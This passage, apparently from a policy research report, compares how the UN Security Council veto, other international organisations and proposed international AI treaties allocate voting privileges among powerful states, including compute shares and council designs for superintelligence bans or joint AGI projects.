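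### The duty to abstain

The Charter already contains one restraint on the veto. Article 27(3) requires a party to a dispute to abstain from voting on substantive decisions about the dispute's peaceful settlement. Between 1946 and 1951, India abstained under this rule four times, Britain three times and Egypt once. One scholar found 16 breaches of the rule between 1952 and 1990. In 1960 Argentina cited the article when it declined to vote on Israel's abduction of the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann from Argentine territory. Hardly any member has cited it as a reason for not voting since.

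When Russia vetoed the draft on Crimea in March 2014, no Council member explaining its vote raised the duty of a party to a dispute to abstain. Security Council Report suggests that the other four permanent members didn't want anyone to apply the duty to them later. In October 2014, Australia, then an elected member, called attention to the rule, according to The Procedure of the UN Security Council. At a meeting in November 2025, Switzerland, speaking for a group of 27, was among the states that wanted the Council to observe the rule, but no Council member joined them.

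Kato (2025), in *Revitalizing the obligatory abstention rule in the UN Security Council*, argues that the rule survives despite its neglect, because states have kept objecting to that neglect and so have never tacitly agreed to end the rule. Applying it is harder. The vetoed draft of 25 February 2022 had eleven votes and would have passed if Russia had abstained. Its sponsors had removed a reference to Chapter VII, where the duty to abstain doesn't apply. But Russia could answer that a text deploring aggression belonged under Chapter VII anyway, or that Ukraine was a "situation" and not the "dispute" the rule requires.

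Russia held the Council's presidency that month, so its own ambassador would have ruled on the question. Nine members could have tried to overrule him, as members did in past arguments over the double veto, but Russia could have claimed a veto over that decision too. Sponsors could make evasion harder by citing Chapter VI in their draft resolutions, which they rarely do now.

Even if the permanent members fully observed this duty, it would not prevent most vetoes. Of the 47 proposals vetoed from 2011 to 2025, at most five were clear cases for applying it, all of them proposals on Ukraine that Russia vetoed. The United States is not formally a party to the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, so the duty would not obviously have stopped its vetoes over Gaza.

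### How the snapback reversed the default

In 2015, Iran agreed with the five permanent members and Germany to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions, and the Council unanimously endorsed the agreement in resolution 2231. The Western governments feared that Russia or China would veto new sanctions if Iran cheated, so the negotiators changed what the Council would vote on.

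| | Ordinary sanctions | Snapback |
|---|---|---|
| What the Council votes on | Imposing sanctions | Keeping sanctions lifted |
| If a permanent member votes against | No sanctions | The old sanctions return |
| Whom a veto helps | The accused state | Its accusers |

A state in the agreement first had to notify the Council of what it believed was "significant non-performance" by Iran. If no member proposed a resolution within ten days to keep the sanctions lifted, the Council's president had to propose one. The old sanctions returned after thirty days unless such a resolution passed, so delay favoured the accusing state.

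The United States left the agreement in 2018 but tried to trigger the snapback in August 2020, arguing that resolution 2231 still named it as a participant. Nearly every other Council member rejected the claim, and the UN did not restore the sanctions.

Britain, France and Germany had a better claim, because they had stayed in the agreement. On 28 August 2025 they notified the Council, citing an Iranian stockpile of enriched uranium more than forty times the agreed limit. South Korea, as president, tabled the required draft to keep the sanctions lifted. On 19 September four members voted for it (Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia), nine voted against, and South Korea and Guyana abstained. A week later a Chinese and Russian draft to extend the agreement for six months got the same result, according to Security Council Report's *Vote on a Draft Resolution to Delay the “Snapback” of UN Sanctions*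 (2025). The sanctions were due to return on 28 September, three weeks before the mechanism would have expired.

China, Russia and Iran say that the UN sanctions on Iran did not return. In a letter of 18 October, published by the United Nations (2025), they argued that the three European states had no standing to complain because they had broken their own commitments and had not completed the nuclear agreement's dispute procedure. The first point has some legal basis. In its Namibia opinion, the International Court of Justice accepted that a party that fails to meet its own obligations can't claim the rights that depend on them. The European governments answered that they had followed resolution 2231, which required only a notification from a participant. They had also begun the dispute procedure in January 2020, though the two sides disagree about whether they completed it.

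No court or panel had the authority to decide who was right, so much depended on the UN's own officials. In 2025 the Secretariat gave notice that the sanctions were back, which it had not done in 2020. A letter of protest in the United Nations (2025) documents accused the Secretariat of taking sides. That December, Council members argued over whether their meeting on Iran was legitimate (UN News, 2025).

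The sanctions on Iran formally returned, along with the sanctions committee and a mandate for a panel of experts. But members still had to agree on a chair and approve the individual experts. Russia and China could prevent both, and in September 2026 they vetoed the renewal of the expert panel. France has been looking for other ways to enforce the sanctions. One option is a monitoring team outside the Council, like the one several governments formed after Russia's veto ended the UN's panel on North Korea, according to Business Standard's *Russia, China veto US proposal to extend UN monitoring of Iran sanctions* (2026).

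The snapback therefore worked as designed in one respect, since Russia and China could not veto the return of the sanctions, but it did not make them comply. Its designers could have reduced the problem by letting the committee and its experts start work without further agreement among the members, and by naming someone to rule on whether a complaint was valid.

### What each device needs from the permanent members

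| Device | What it does to a veto | Consent needed from permanent members |
|---|---|---|
| Uniting for Peace | Moves the question to the Assembly, which can only recommend | None |
| Resolution 76/262 | Raises the political cost | None |
| Restraint pledges | Raise the political cost for states that sign | From each one that is to be bound |
| Duty to abstain | Removes the veto in some disputes | Given in 1945, but they can resist its use |
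| Snapback | Makes a veto restore sanctions | Once, in advance |

Other states can use the first two devices over a permanent member's objection, but neither turns a defeated draft into a binding decision. The duty to abstain could do that if the Council enforced it. The snapback is the only device that has changed the legal effect of a veto in a recent crisis, and all five permanent members had to agree to it before they knew when anyone would use it. Russia and China accepted it in 2015 for one country and for ten years, as part of a deal they wanted. They would be much less likely to accept it for every subject the Council handles.

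## Do other international organisations adjust privileges when power shifts?

The UN Charter lists the five permanent members by name, so they keep their seats however much their power declines. Some other international bodies give privileges to whichever states pass a test, such as being among the most advanced in nuclear technology, and repeat the test at intervals. In principle, a state that falls behind then loses its privilege whether or not it agrees, but whether this happens depends largely on who applies the test and how exact it is.

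| Body | Privilege | Who qualifies | Who decides, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| League of Nations Council | Permanent seat | The main victors of 1918, plus any state added later | The Council unanimously, with a majority of the Assembly |
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | One-year seat on the Board | States most advanced in atomic technology | The outgoing Board, every year |
| International Labour Organization (ILO) | Reserved seat on the Governing Body | Ten states of "chief industrial importance" | The Governing Body, "as occasion requires" |
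| International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | Three-year Council seat | States of chief importance in air transport | The Assembly, by election |
| International Monetary Fund (IMF) | Extra votes | Members with large quotas | 85% of the votes, with a review at least every five years |

### The League's permanent seats

The League of Nations Covenant gave permanent Council seats to Britain, France, Italy, Japan and the United States, which never took up its seat. The Council could add permanent members with the approval of a majority of the Assembly, without amending the Covenant or seeking ratification. But the Council had to decide unanimously, so even a state with a temporary seat could block a new permanent member.

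Germany had agreed to join the League of Nations in 1926 on condition that it received a permanent seat on the Council, and Brazil, Poland and Spain then asked for permanent seats too. That March Brazil, an elected member of the Council, refused to accept Germany's seat unless it got its own, and a special session of the Assembly ended without admitting Germany. The other members raised the number of elected seats from six to nine and allowed some holders to stand for re-election immediately, which satisfied Poland. Brazil announced in June that it was leaving the League, which the other members evidently preferred to losing Germany, and Germany took its seat in September.

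The Soviet Union got a permanent seat in the same way in 1934. The League had then changed its list of permanent members twice in under ten years, while the UN has not changed its list in eighty. These changes did not keep the great powers in the League. Japan, Germany and Italy all left during the 1930s, and after the League expelled the Soviet Union, only Britain and France still had permanent seats. The three that left had quarrelled with the League over conquest or rearmament, and having a permanent seat did not resolve those disputes.

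### The most advanced in atomic technology

The IAEA promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its General Conference, where every member state has a vote, elects 22 of the 35 members of the Board of Governors. The outgoing Board designates the other 13 each year. Ten of these are supposed to be the states most advanced in atomic technology, and the other three are the most advanced states in those of the agency's eight regions that the ten do not represent. Designated members have no veto, but they make up just over a third of the Board, so together they could block decisions that need a two-thirds majority, such as the budget.

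*A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew 2026), a history based on the agency's archives, lists the members of several early Boards. In 1957 the technologically advanced members were Canada, France, the Soviet Union, Britain, the United States, Australia, Brazil, India, Japan and South Africa. Six years later Argentina had replaced Brazil, and the other nine remained. In 1969 the American delegate remarked that the Board had "11 de facto permanent members". By 1973 the group included all ten original members, plus West Germany and Italy.

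The annual test displaced hardly anyone. West Germany and Italy came in after an amendment raised the number of top places from five to nine. When China joined the agency in 1984, the Board agreed without discussion to recommend one more designated seat. China took its seat that year, although the amendment adding it did not enter into force until 1990. In each case the agency made room for rising states by adding seats, so the states already seated lost very little.

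The IAEA's statute doesn't say how to measure "most advanced", which helps the states that already benefit from the test, because they sit on the Board that applies it. In 1956 Egypt argued that countries claiming superiority should have to prove it. In 1982 Spain proposed using nuclear generating capacity as the measure, in a Board that would grow with the agency's membership. Developing countries largely ignored the proposal because they wanted more elected seats, and the Soviet Union saw no need for such a radical change. In 1988 a working group compared six ways of sharing out seats, including by population, research capability and financial contributions, and concluded that no single factor was enough. In the 1990s, according to Mayhew, an expert group reached a fair amount of agreement on which indicators to use for designation, but not on how to weight them.

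South Africa lost its place on the Board of the International Atomic Energy Agency in June 1977, when the Board designated Egypt for Africa instead because members objected to apartheid. The Board needed neither an amendment nor South Africa's consent, whereas removing a permanent member of the Security Council would require both. But the Board had to ignore its own criterion, nuclear advancement, since South Africa's nuclear industry was far ahead of Egypt's. Members could use the same discretion to keep a state whose industry has fallen behind.

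The elected seats on the IAEA's Board have a worse record of adjustment. No state has a veto over amendments to the IAEA's statute, which take effect once two-thirds of the members accept them. The first enlargement of the Board took about sixteen months to enter into force, and the next under three years. The General Conference adopted the third, which would expand the Board to 43 members, in 1999 after more than two decades of talks. By 2025, 68 states had accepted it, out of the 120 required.

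Since 2017 states have accepted the 1999 amendment at a rate of one a year. The number of acceptances needed has risen faster, from 96 in 2007 to 120 in 2025, because new states have joined the agency. If these rates continue, the amendment will never enter into force. It also requires 90% of those voting, in the Board and then in the General Conference, to approve a list that assigns every member to a region. No list has been adopted, and Arab governments have opposed including Israel in the Middle Eastern group. An amendment rule can evidently prevent reform even when no member has a veto.

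### Chief importance in industry and in the air

The International Labour Organization (ILO) sets labour standards and gives employers and workers seats beside governments. Its rules reserve ten of the Governing Body's 28 government seats for the states "of chief industrial importance". There were eight such states at first, and under the 1919 text in the US State Department's *Chapter I.—Organisation (Art. 387 to 399)*, the League Council, a body outside the ILO, settled disputes over which states qualified. India protested at being left off the list, and the Council added it in 1922. In 1935 the United States and the Soviet Union, which had just joined the ILO, took the seats of Belgium and Canada.

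Since then the list has become much harder to change. The same ten states have held the seats for decades: Brazil, China, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Russia, Britain and the United States. In 1986 the organisation's members adopted an amendment to abolish the reserved seats, but forty years later it was still not in force. It needs ratification by two-thirds of all members, including at least five of the ten, so any six of the ten can block it.

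In spring 2026 the Governing Body decided to apply the test again. It put the decision on its agenda for that November and asked for a proposal on appointing a committee of experts, according to the ILO's *Report of the Chairperson of the Governing Body for the period 2025–26* (2026). India's delegate questioned whether the Governing Body had a mandate for a fresh determination, asked what had happened to make one necessary, and wanted any decision taken by consensus. He added that changing the seats before the UN enlarged its Security Council would undermine the exercise's credibility.

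India, which has no permanent seat on the Security Council, complains that the pursuit of consensus there protects the status quo, yet it asks for consensus at the ILO, where it has a reserved seat. This looks inconsistent, though India can point out that it has ratified the amendment to abolish that seat. The weak point in the ILO's rule is the phrase "as occasion requires", which lets a state with a reserved seat argue that the occasion has not arisen.

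The International Civil Aviation Organization sets the technical rules for international flights. Its Assembly elects the whole Council every three years, and the treaty requires it to give adequate representation to states of chief importance in air transport, to others that contribute most to air navigation facilities, and to every major region. Even a leading aviation state therefore has to win a vote. China moved from the second of these categories to the first in 2004. Russia lost its seat in 2022, seven months after invading Ukraine, when it got 80 votes and needed 86. It failed to win the seat back in 2025.

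Russia was still a large aviation state, and South Africa was still a nuclear one. In both bodies, members used a periodic decision to punish a government they objected to. Whether that is a merit depends on what the privilege is for. An aviation council can do without Russia fairly easily. But if a majority could vote a nuclear power off a security council, the council would again face the League's problem of losing the states it most needed to restrain.

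### The IMF's formula and its veto

The IMF ought to be the best case for automatic adjustment, because it has a formula. Each member has a quota, which determines what it pays in and most of its votes. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a rough research note, describes the components of the calculation. With the weights agreed in 2008, it is:

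Calculated quota = (0.50 × output + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

Each item is measured as the country's share of the world total. Output is a weighted average, with 60% of the weight on output at market exchange rates and 40% on output adjusted for price differences. Openness measures payments to and from other countries, and variability measures how much a country's receipts and capital flows fluctuate. The exponent slightly narrows the gap between large and small economies, and the results are scaled to add up to 100%.

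The IMF's quota formula is only advisory. Governments negotiate the actual quotas, and any change needs 85% of the votes. The United States has 16.5%, so it can block a change that every other member supports, though the rules don't explicitly give it a veto. It had about a third of the votes in the 1940s. As its share neared 20%, members raised the majority needed to amend the IMF's treaty from 80% to 85%, so the United States kept its veto despite losing votes.

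In December 2010, members of the International Monetary Fund agreed to double total quotas and shift about six percentage points of quota share towards emerging economies. The American government had helped negotiate the deal, but Congress did not approve it until December 2015, and it took effect in January 2016.

| Share of IMF votes (%) | Before the reform | After the reform |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.7 | 16.5 |
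| Japan | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| China | 3.8 | 6.1 |
| Germany | 5.8 | 5.3 |
| India | 2.3 | 2.6 |

The IMF's 2010 quota reform raised China's share considerably and barely reduced that of the United States, yet it waited five years for approval by the US Congress. The next review ended in 2020 without any increase in quotas. In the latest, which ended in December 2023, members agreed to raise every quota by 50%, which would leave each member's share unchanged.

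Even a review that tried to correct the shares would work slowly, because the IMF cannot cut a member's quota without its consent. It can only give more of each increase to the underrepresented. Suppose total quotas grow by a fraction g, and the members distribute a fraction f of the increase by the formula and the rest in proportion to existing quotas. Then:

Change in a member's share = (f × g / (1 + g)) × (calculated share − present share)

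Take a country with 6.4% of quotas to which the formula would give 14%, which is roughly China's position, and an increase of 50%.

| Part of the increase distributed by formula | New share |
|---|---|
| None | 6.4% |
| 40% | 7.4% |
| All of it | 8.9% |

At best, each review closes a third of the country's remaining gap. At that rate, closing 90% of the original gap would take six reviews, or about thirty years at the usual interval, even if the country's economy stopped gaining on the others in the meantime.

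The United States can similarly use its veto to block changes that would end the veto. If the American quota stayed fixed and everyone else's votes rose by 12%, the United States would fall to 15% and lose its power to block. But the increase would need 85% of the votes, so the United States would have to approve it. Unlike the Security Council, the IMF has moved votes between members many times, but never far enough to remove the American veto, the most important privilege.

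### Why some bodies adjust

The political scientist Phillip Lipscy, in *Renegotiating the World Order* (2017), attributes the differences to outside options. If dissatisfied states can easily get the same service elsewhere, an organisation has to accommodate them or lose their business. The states in charge can delay reform when the organisation has no serious competitor.

Lipscy's best evidence comes from comparing the IMF with the World Bank. Governments founded them together in 1944, with nearly the same members and similar weighted voting. A country that wants a development loan can also try a regional bank or a friendly government, while one in a currency crisis has few alternatives to the IMF. Lipscy therefore expects the Bank to adjust its votes more readily, and finds that it has. Japan became the Bank's second-largest shareholder in 1984, but it tied with Germany for second place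 at the IMF only under a review agreed in 1990.

Intelsat, the organisation set up in 1964 to run communications satellites, seems to fit too. According to Forethought, the United States could have built the system alone but wanted the political benefits of an international body. Members' votes depended on how much they used the satellites. At first, important decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5%, falling to 8.5% after sixty days. The later permanent agreements replaced this with a two-thirds majority. The early American privilege was part of temporary agreements that had to be renegotiated, which may explain the change as much as Intelsat's competitors do.

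Bernhard Zangl and colleagues argue in *Imperfect Adaptation* (2016) that established powers give way when a rising power can credibly threaten to undermine an institution, and only as far as the threat forces them to. They apply this argument to the IMF and the World Trade Organization. In the trade talks of the 2000s, no deal could pass without Brazil and India, so they took the places of Canada and Japan in the small group that negotiated first, without any change to the rules.

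The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank is an example of a rival institution that could put pressure on existing ones to reform. China proposed it in 2013, while the IMF reform was stuck in Congress, and Britain and Germany joined over American objections. Congress approved the IMF reform about six months after the new bank's founders signed its charter. The timing is weak evidence that the bank influenced Congress, because it lends for roads and power stations and so competes more with the World Bank than with the IMF. The bank's voting rules are more informative, because China gave itself the same kind of veto that the United States has at the IMF. China has about 26% of the votes, and major decisions need 75%.

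Lipscy's theory makes different predictions about the Security Council depending on what one thinks the Council supplies. If it supplies security, it has many competitors, because strong states can rely on allies or their own armies, so it should adjust or lose work. If it supplies sanctions that bind every state, it has no competitors and should stay rigid. The Council has kept its permanent seats unchanged while other bodies have taken over some of its work. This is consistent with the theory but only weak evidence for it, because the theory allows for both rigidity and decline.

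If Zangl and colleagues are right, speeches about fairness should achieve little, and organised refusal to cooperate should achieve more. Events in 1998 support this. African states threatened to defy the sanctions on Libya, and the United States and Britain gave way within three months. India could try something similar by withdrawing its peacekeepers or ignoring sanctions until it got a permanent seat. It has not, probably because doing so would damage an institution it wants to help run, and because China might not mind.

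That last difficulty is specific to the Council. At the IMF, a rising power has to persuade one government with a veto, but to amend the Charter it has to persuade five. Their interests differ, so a threat that frightens the United States may please China. If there were an 80% chance of persuading each government, and those chances were independent, the chance of persuading all five would be only 33%.

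### Comparing bodies with different stakes

States chose these rules knowing what was at stake, so the comparison doesn't show that the Security Council would have adapted to shifts in power if its founders had written a criterion instead of naming five states. States accepted annual designation at the IAEA partly because a designated member has one vote in 35 and no veto. If the seat had come with the power to block sanctions, the great powers might have insisted on being named. The low stakes may explain both the flexible rule and the record of adjustment.

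Comparing the same states across several bodies rules out one alternative explanation, that the candidates for permanent seats have not gained enough power to deserve recognition.

| | Japan | Germany | India | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent seat on the Security Council | No | No | No | No |
| Designated seat at the IAEA | From 1957 | By 1973 | From 1957 | In turn with Argentina |
| Reserved seat at the ILO | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
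| ICAO seat as a leading aviation state | Yes | Yes | No, middle category | Yes |
| Share of IMF votes | 6.1% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 2.2% |

Other organisations have recognised all four as leading states, some of them for half a century or more. A lack of power therefore can't explain why the Security Council hasn't done the same. The table doesn't show whether the obstacle is how the Charter is written or the value of the privileges it protects.

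The IMF and the World Bank come closest to a fair test, since they differ in little besides the alternatives open to borrowers. The Security Council has no equally close counterpart. The most similar body is the League Council, which also dealt with war and peace and did admit new permanent members. But every member of the League Council already had a veto, so Germany's permanent seat in 1926 took no blocking power from Britain or France, whereas a sixth veto in the Security Council would end the monopoly of the five permanent members.

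## What privileges would proposed AI institutions give the states with the most computing power?

Most of the main proposals for an international AI body name its privileged members, as the UN Charter does, but they differ on which states to name. Few would instead choose them by a test, which is what the IAEA tries to do. If the test were computing power, the United States would come first on every common measure, with China a distant second.

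### Who has the computing power?

Nobody has a full count of the world's AI chips, so the national shares are estimates. The research organisation Epoch AI traces chips through customs records and production data. Its *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. An older Epoch AI estimate, based on the location of known chip clusters, put the United States at about three-quarters of the world's capacity and China at 15% in May 2025. The methods differ, so the two figures for China don't show a decline.

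China's share is harder to estimate, because American export controls restrict the chips it can buy and smugglers bring in more. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. (One H100-equivalent is the capacity of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.) The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's compute. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world total at 17.1 million. Combining these figures gives China about 9% to 17% of the total.

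Private companies own most of this compute. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, all American, held 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Most developers of the leading models don't own the chips they train on, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners*. If Microsoft owned a data centre in Malaysia and rented it to a French company, the chips would count as Malaysian by location, American by ownership and French by use. A treaty that gave states votes for compute would have to choose which of these three measures to use.

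World capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, so even a large gap in compute amounts to a fairly short delay. If a follower's stock grows at that rate, the time it needs to reach the leader's present stock is:

Delay in years = log(leader's stock / follower's stock) / log(yearly growth factor)

The United States has 72% of the world's compute and China has 10%, which puts China about 1.7 years behind. A country with 1% is about 3.6 years behind the United States. The gap in model quality seems smaller. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) guess that if only the United States stopped advancing AI, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped, they think the next competitor would need a couple of years.

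Nvidia's chips account for over 60% of the world's AI compute, but one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main alternative, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project, nevertheless assumes that China's share of world compute will rise from 11% to about 15% by 2031. The two forecasts probably can't both be right unless China gets far more chips from abroad.

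### Five reserved seats without a veto

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a draft treaty online to accompany their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at every mental task, would kill everyone if companies built it with anything like present methods. Their treaty would ban its development and set up an International Superintelligence Agency to enforce the ban.

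The agency's Executive Council resembles the Security Council in its membership but not in its voting rules. Under *Article III* of If Anyone Builds It, it has fifteen members, with five seats for the Security Council's permanent members and ten for states elected to two-year terms. Each member has one vote, and a majority is enough for every decision except appointing or dismissing the Director-General, which needs two-thirds. A majority can therefore approve a challenge inspection, which is an inspection of a site where someone suspects a violation.

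No permanent member could block a decision alone, and all five together couldn't stop a majority of the fifteen members. Any eight members could therefore send inspectors into an American or Chinese data centre over the host's objection. Choosing a Director-General would take a two-thirds vote, which the ten elected members could supply without the permanent five. On the Shapley-Shubik index, each member would have 6.7% of the voting power, whereas a permanent member of the Security Council has 19.6%.

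The five would still have the advantage of permanent seats. If all 193 UN members joined and the other states took equal turns, each of those states would be on the council about one year in nineteen.

The quorum rule may give the five more power than the drafters intended. Two-thirds of the council must be present, so any six members could block a decision by staying away, which would not work in the Security Council. The five would need only one elected ally to block a decision this way.

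The reserved seats have little to do with compute. Only 18% of the world's compute is outside the United States and China, and Russia, Britain and France share it with every other country. In 2025, Epoch AI described France's role as marginal. The article refers to the Security Council's permanent members without naming the five states, so a change in the UN's list would presumably change the agency's too.

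### A council of two

Two months after the book came out, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, published the draft by Scher and colleagues. It has the same aim and many of the same provisions, including a Director-General with a four-year term, but its voting rule is almost the opposite.

The Executive Council starts with two members, the United States and China. They must agree on every active decision, and if they don't, nothing changes. Each can also veto decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, which runs the system from day to day. The council's members fund the regular budget.

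The drafters give two reasons for such a small council. No agreement could work if either country stayed out, and an agreement that needs fewer parties' consent is easier to adapt when the technology changes. They say in their commentary that they don't want to prejudge who will sit on the council, but the article names two states and sets no test for admitting others. Changing the council's structure requires an amendment, which either state could block.

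The table shows what happens if either the United States or China objects.

| Decision | Result of one objection |
|---|---|
| Tighten or relax the limits on AI training | The old limits stay |
| Keep an emergency limit beyond thirty days | The limit lapses |
| Order a challenge inspection, even of the objector | No inspection |
| Find that a state broke the agreement, even the objector | No finding |
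| Let another country carry out a medium-sized training run | The run can't start |
| Dismiss the Director-General | The Director-General stays |
| Amend the agreement or enlarge the council | No change |

The row on training runs has no parallel in the Security Council. The draft bans new runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs. Smaller runs above 10²² FLOP, roughly a week's work for sixteen H100 chips, need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site. A Brazilian company would therefore need American and Chinese consent for such a run, while Brazil would have no say over American or Chinese runs. The technical body could exempt uses it considers safe, such as medical technology, but either the United States or China could veto the exemption.

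The effect of a veto also depends on the decision, since blocking a training run prevents AI development but blocking tighter limits may permit it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. Their agreement would ban the research that causes this decline. If the decline continued anyway, a training run at the legal limit could after three years achieve what would take 27 times as much compute today. Either state could therefore weaken the ban by refusing to update it. Because the agreement has no end date, each state would also have a reverse veto, which is the power to block the lifting of the limits.

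A state suspected of cheating could veto an inspection of its own sites. The draft partly makes up for this by giving the United States and China all the information the technical body collects and by letting them use their own intelligence services. It also allows any party with credible evidence of a dangerous project to take "Protective Actions", from cyber attacks to military strikes, which the council reviews only afterwards.

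This makes the veto less protective than the Security Council's. China could stop the AI council from inspecting a Chinese data centre but couldn't stop the United States from claiming a right to destroy it. The review would also be unequal, because if the council has to reach consensus on whether an attack was justified, the United States or China could block a finding against itself, but no other attacking state could.

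Parties outside the council would have less say over the rules than ordinary members have at the UN, where most of them must also approve an amendment. Under this draft, the council can adopt an amendment by consensus, and it then takes effect for every party. Other states may suggest changes and attend a review conference every three years. A state that disliked a change could leave after twelve months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and would remain open to attack if it resumed dangerous work.

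Scher and colleagues write that their council emulates "the NPT's Board of Governors", evidently meaning the IAEA's. That board is a weak precedent because none of its members has a veto.

### Votes in proportion to investment

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes that governments build artificial general intelligence (AGI) together instead of banning it. It defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. Members would need the project's permission for any other training run above 10²⁷ FLOP. Forethought presents the note as work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong.

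Votes follow equity, the share of the project that each member owns.

| Holder | Equity | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| Eight other founding members | 15% | Yes |
| All countries "in good standing" | 10% | Not clear for non-members |
| Later investors | 23% | Countries yes, companies no |

Among the other founders, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence with the United States, while the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany matter to the supply of chips. China has the second-largest share of compute, but it isn't a founder because Forethought presumes that the United States wouldn't accept it. It may join later as an ordinary investor, with no special position.

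Most decisions need a simple majority, which the United States has by itself. This is more than a veto, because it could make decisions as well as block them. Permission for outside training runs isn't on the list of major decisions, so the United States could apparently refuse a British company's request even if every other member voted to grant it.

Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes. These include the values a model should have, when to release it and any amendment of the treaty. The United States can block such a decision, but to pass one it needs nearly 15 percentage points of the vote from others. The eight other founders together have just enough to provide this.

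That safeguard depends on how non-voting equity is counted. If companies bought the whole 23% and the project divided the voting power among everyone else, the United States would hold 52/77 of the votes, or 67.5%, and could make even major decisions alone. The main text of the note prevents this by also requiring the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine. The draft treaty in the appendix, whose wording would bind members, leaves that condition out.

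Forethought also proposes physical safeguards against an American takeover. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of all founding members would have access to switches that shut the centres down. If the technology allows, the project would encrypt each model, divide it among the founders and require two-thirds of them to unlock it. If any one founder could use a switch alone, the switch would give New Zealand a stronger veto than its votes could.

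The plan borrows from Intelsat, the satellite organisation. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes and a guarantee that its share would never fall below 50.5%, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Votes followed each member's expected use of the system, estimated from international telephone calls and domestic calls over more than two thousand kilometres. Including the domestic calls raised the American share because of places like Hawaii and Guam. A formula that allocated votes by computing power would be just as open to such choices about what to count.

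Intelsat's permanent terms, which replaced its temporary ones in 1973, capped the American share of the votes at 40%, however much the United States used the satellites. Forethought's proposed AGI treaty would also be temporary. Its members would have to make "definitive arrangements" within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first.

This is weaker than a sunset clause, because the draft doesn't say what happens if the talks fail. If the interim terms simply continued, the United States could keep its majority by refusing to agree, much as the UN veto has remained in place despite a promised review. The United States did give up its majority in Intelsat on schedule, but it had joined largely to win over other countries during the Cold War, and it may not have the same reason to compromise over AGI.

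### Power without a voting rule

A state can also have power without extra votes if other states need its chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, outlines an international agency that would check how each country regulates advanced AI. Under a separate agreement, only countries the agency had certified could import the best chips. Belfield notes that many steps in making these chips involve only one to three companies, while the controlled goods used in nuclear programmes each have 6 to 59 manufacturers.

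Such a system would give most power to the countries that export chips and to whoever controls certification. A country that depends on imports would have to comply or fall behind, while one with its own chip industry could more easily refuse. Belfield also describes an AI project led by the United States with allies and private companies, which would build American leadership into its design.

Plan A, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, recommends a deal between the United States and China to delay superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. The two countries would locate nearly all the world's AI chips and move them to data centres that each could inspect, then together raise a shared limit on AI capabilities. Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, describes other countries in *Introducing Plan A*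 (2026) as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". These countries would follow the rules in return for access to AI, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth.

Plan A doesn't set out how the United States and China would settle a disagreement. In one episode, in 2031, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning after release. American regulators want to ban the method, but Chinese regulators don't. The two presidents threaten and shout at each other until China agrees to a ban that applies to both countries. More generally, everyone bans a practice if "a majority of nations (weighted by bargaining clout)" consider it unsafe.

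An online critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that agreements exist to replace this sort of bargaining with rules. It argues that the gap isn't an oversight, because any rule that suited Washington would tend not to suit Beijing, and neither would want a third country to have the deciding vote. One of the scenario's authors replied that they had debated how much structure to include, would welcome a better structure, and thought even this loose arrangement would improve on the present race.

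The reply is reasonable as a defence of an unfinished plan, but the missing rule affects whether governments would sign. Under Plan A, each country could disable the other's AI chips but would lose its own as a result. This threat is a kind of veto, and it would favour whichever country depended less on AI. The critique suggests that China might one day gain by destroying both sides' compute if the American economy relied on it more. A state with a named seat at least knows what it can block, and can do so without threatening anything.

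Unlike a named seat, bargaining power adjusts as countries rise and fall. But without a regular test or vote, a rising country would have to prove its strength in a confrontation. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* cites the scenario's own estimate of about a 48% chance that the deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years.

### The terms compared

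The table covers the proposals that specify who would make decisions, or at least describe how governments would reach them.

| Proposal | Who is privileged, and how chosen | What they can block | If members can't agree | Amendment and expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | The Security Council's five permanent members, through the UN's list | Nothing alone | A proposal without a majority fails; emergency limits lapse after 30 days | All parties revise the annexes on the council's recommendation; Article III sets no end date for the seats |
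| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | The United States and China, by name | All active council decisions, the technical body's decisions and monitored training runs | Existing limits stay; unapproved runs can't start | Consensus of the council; no expiry |
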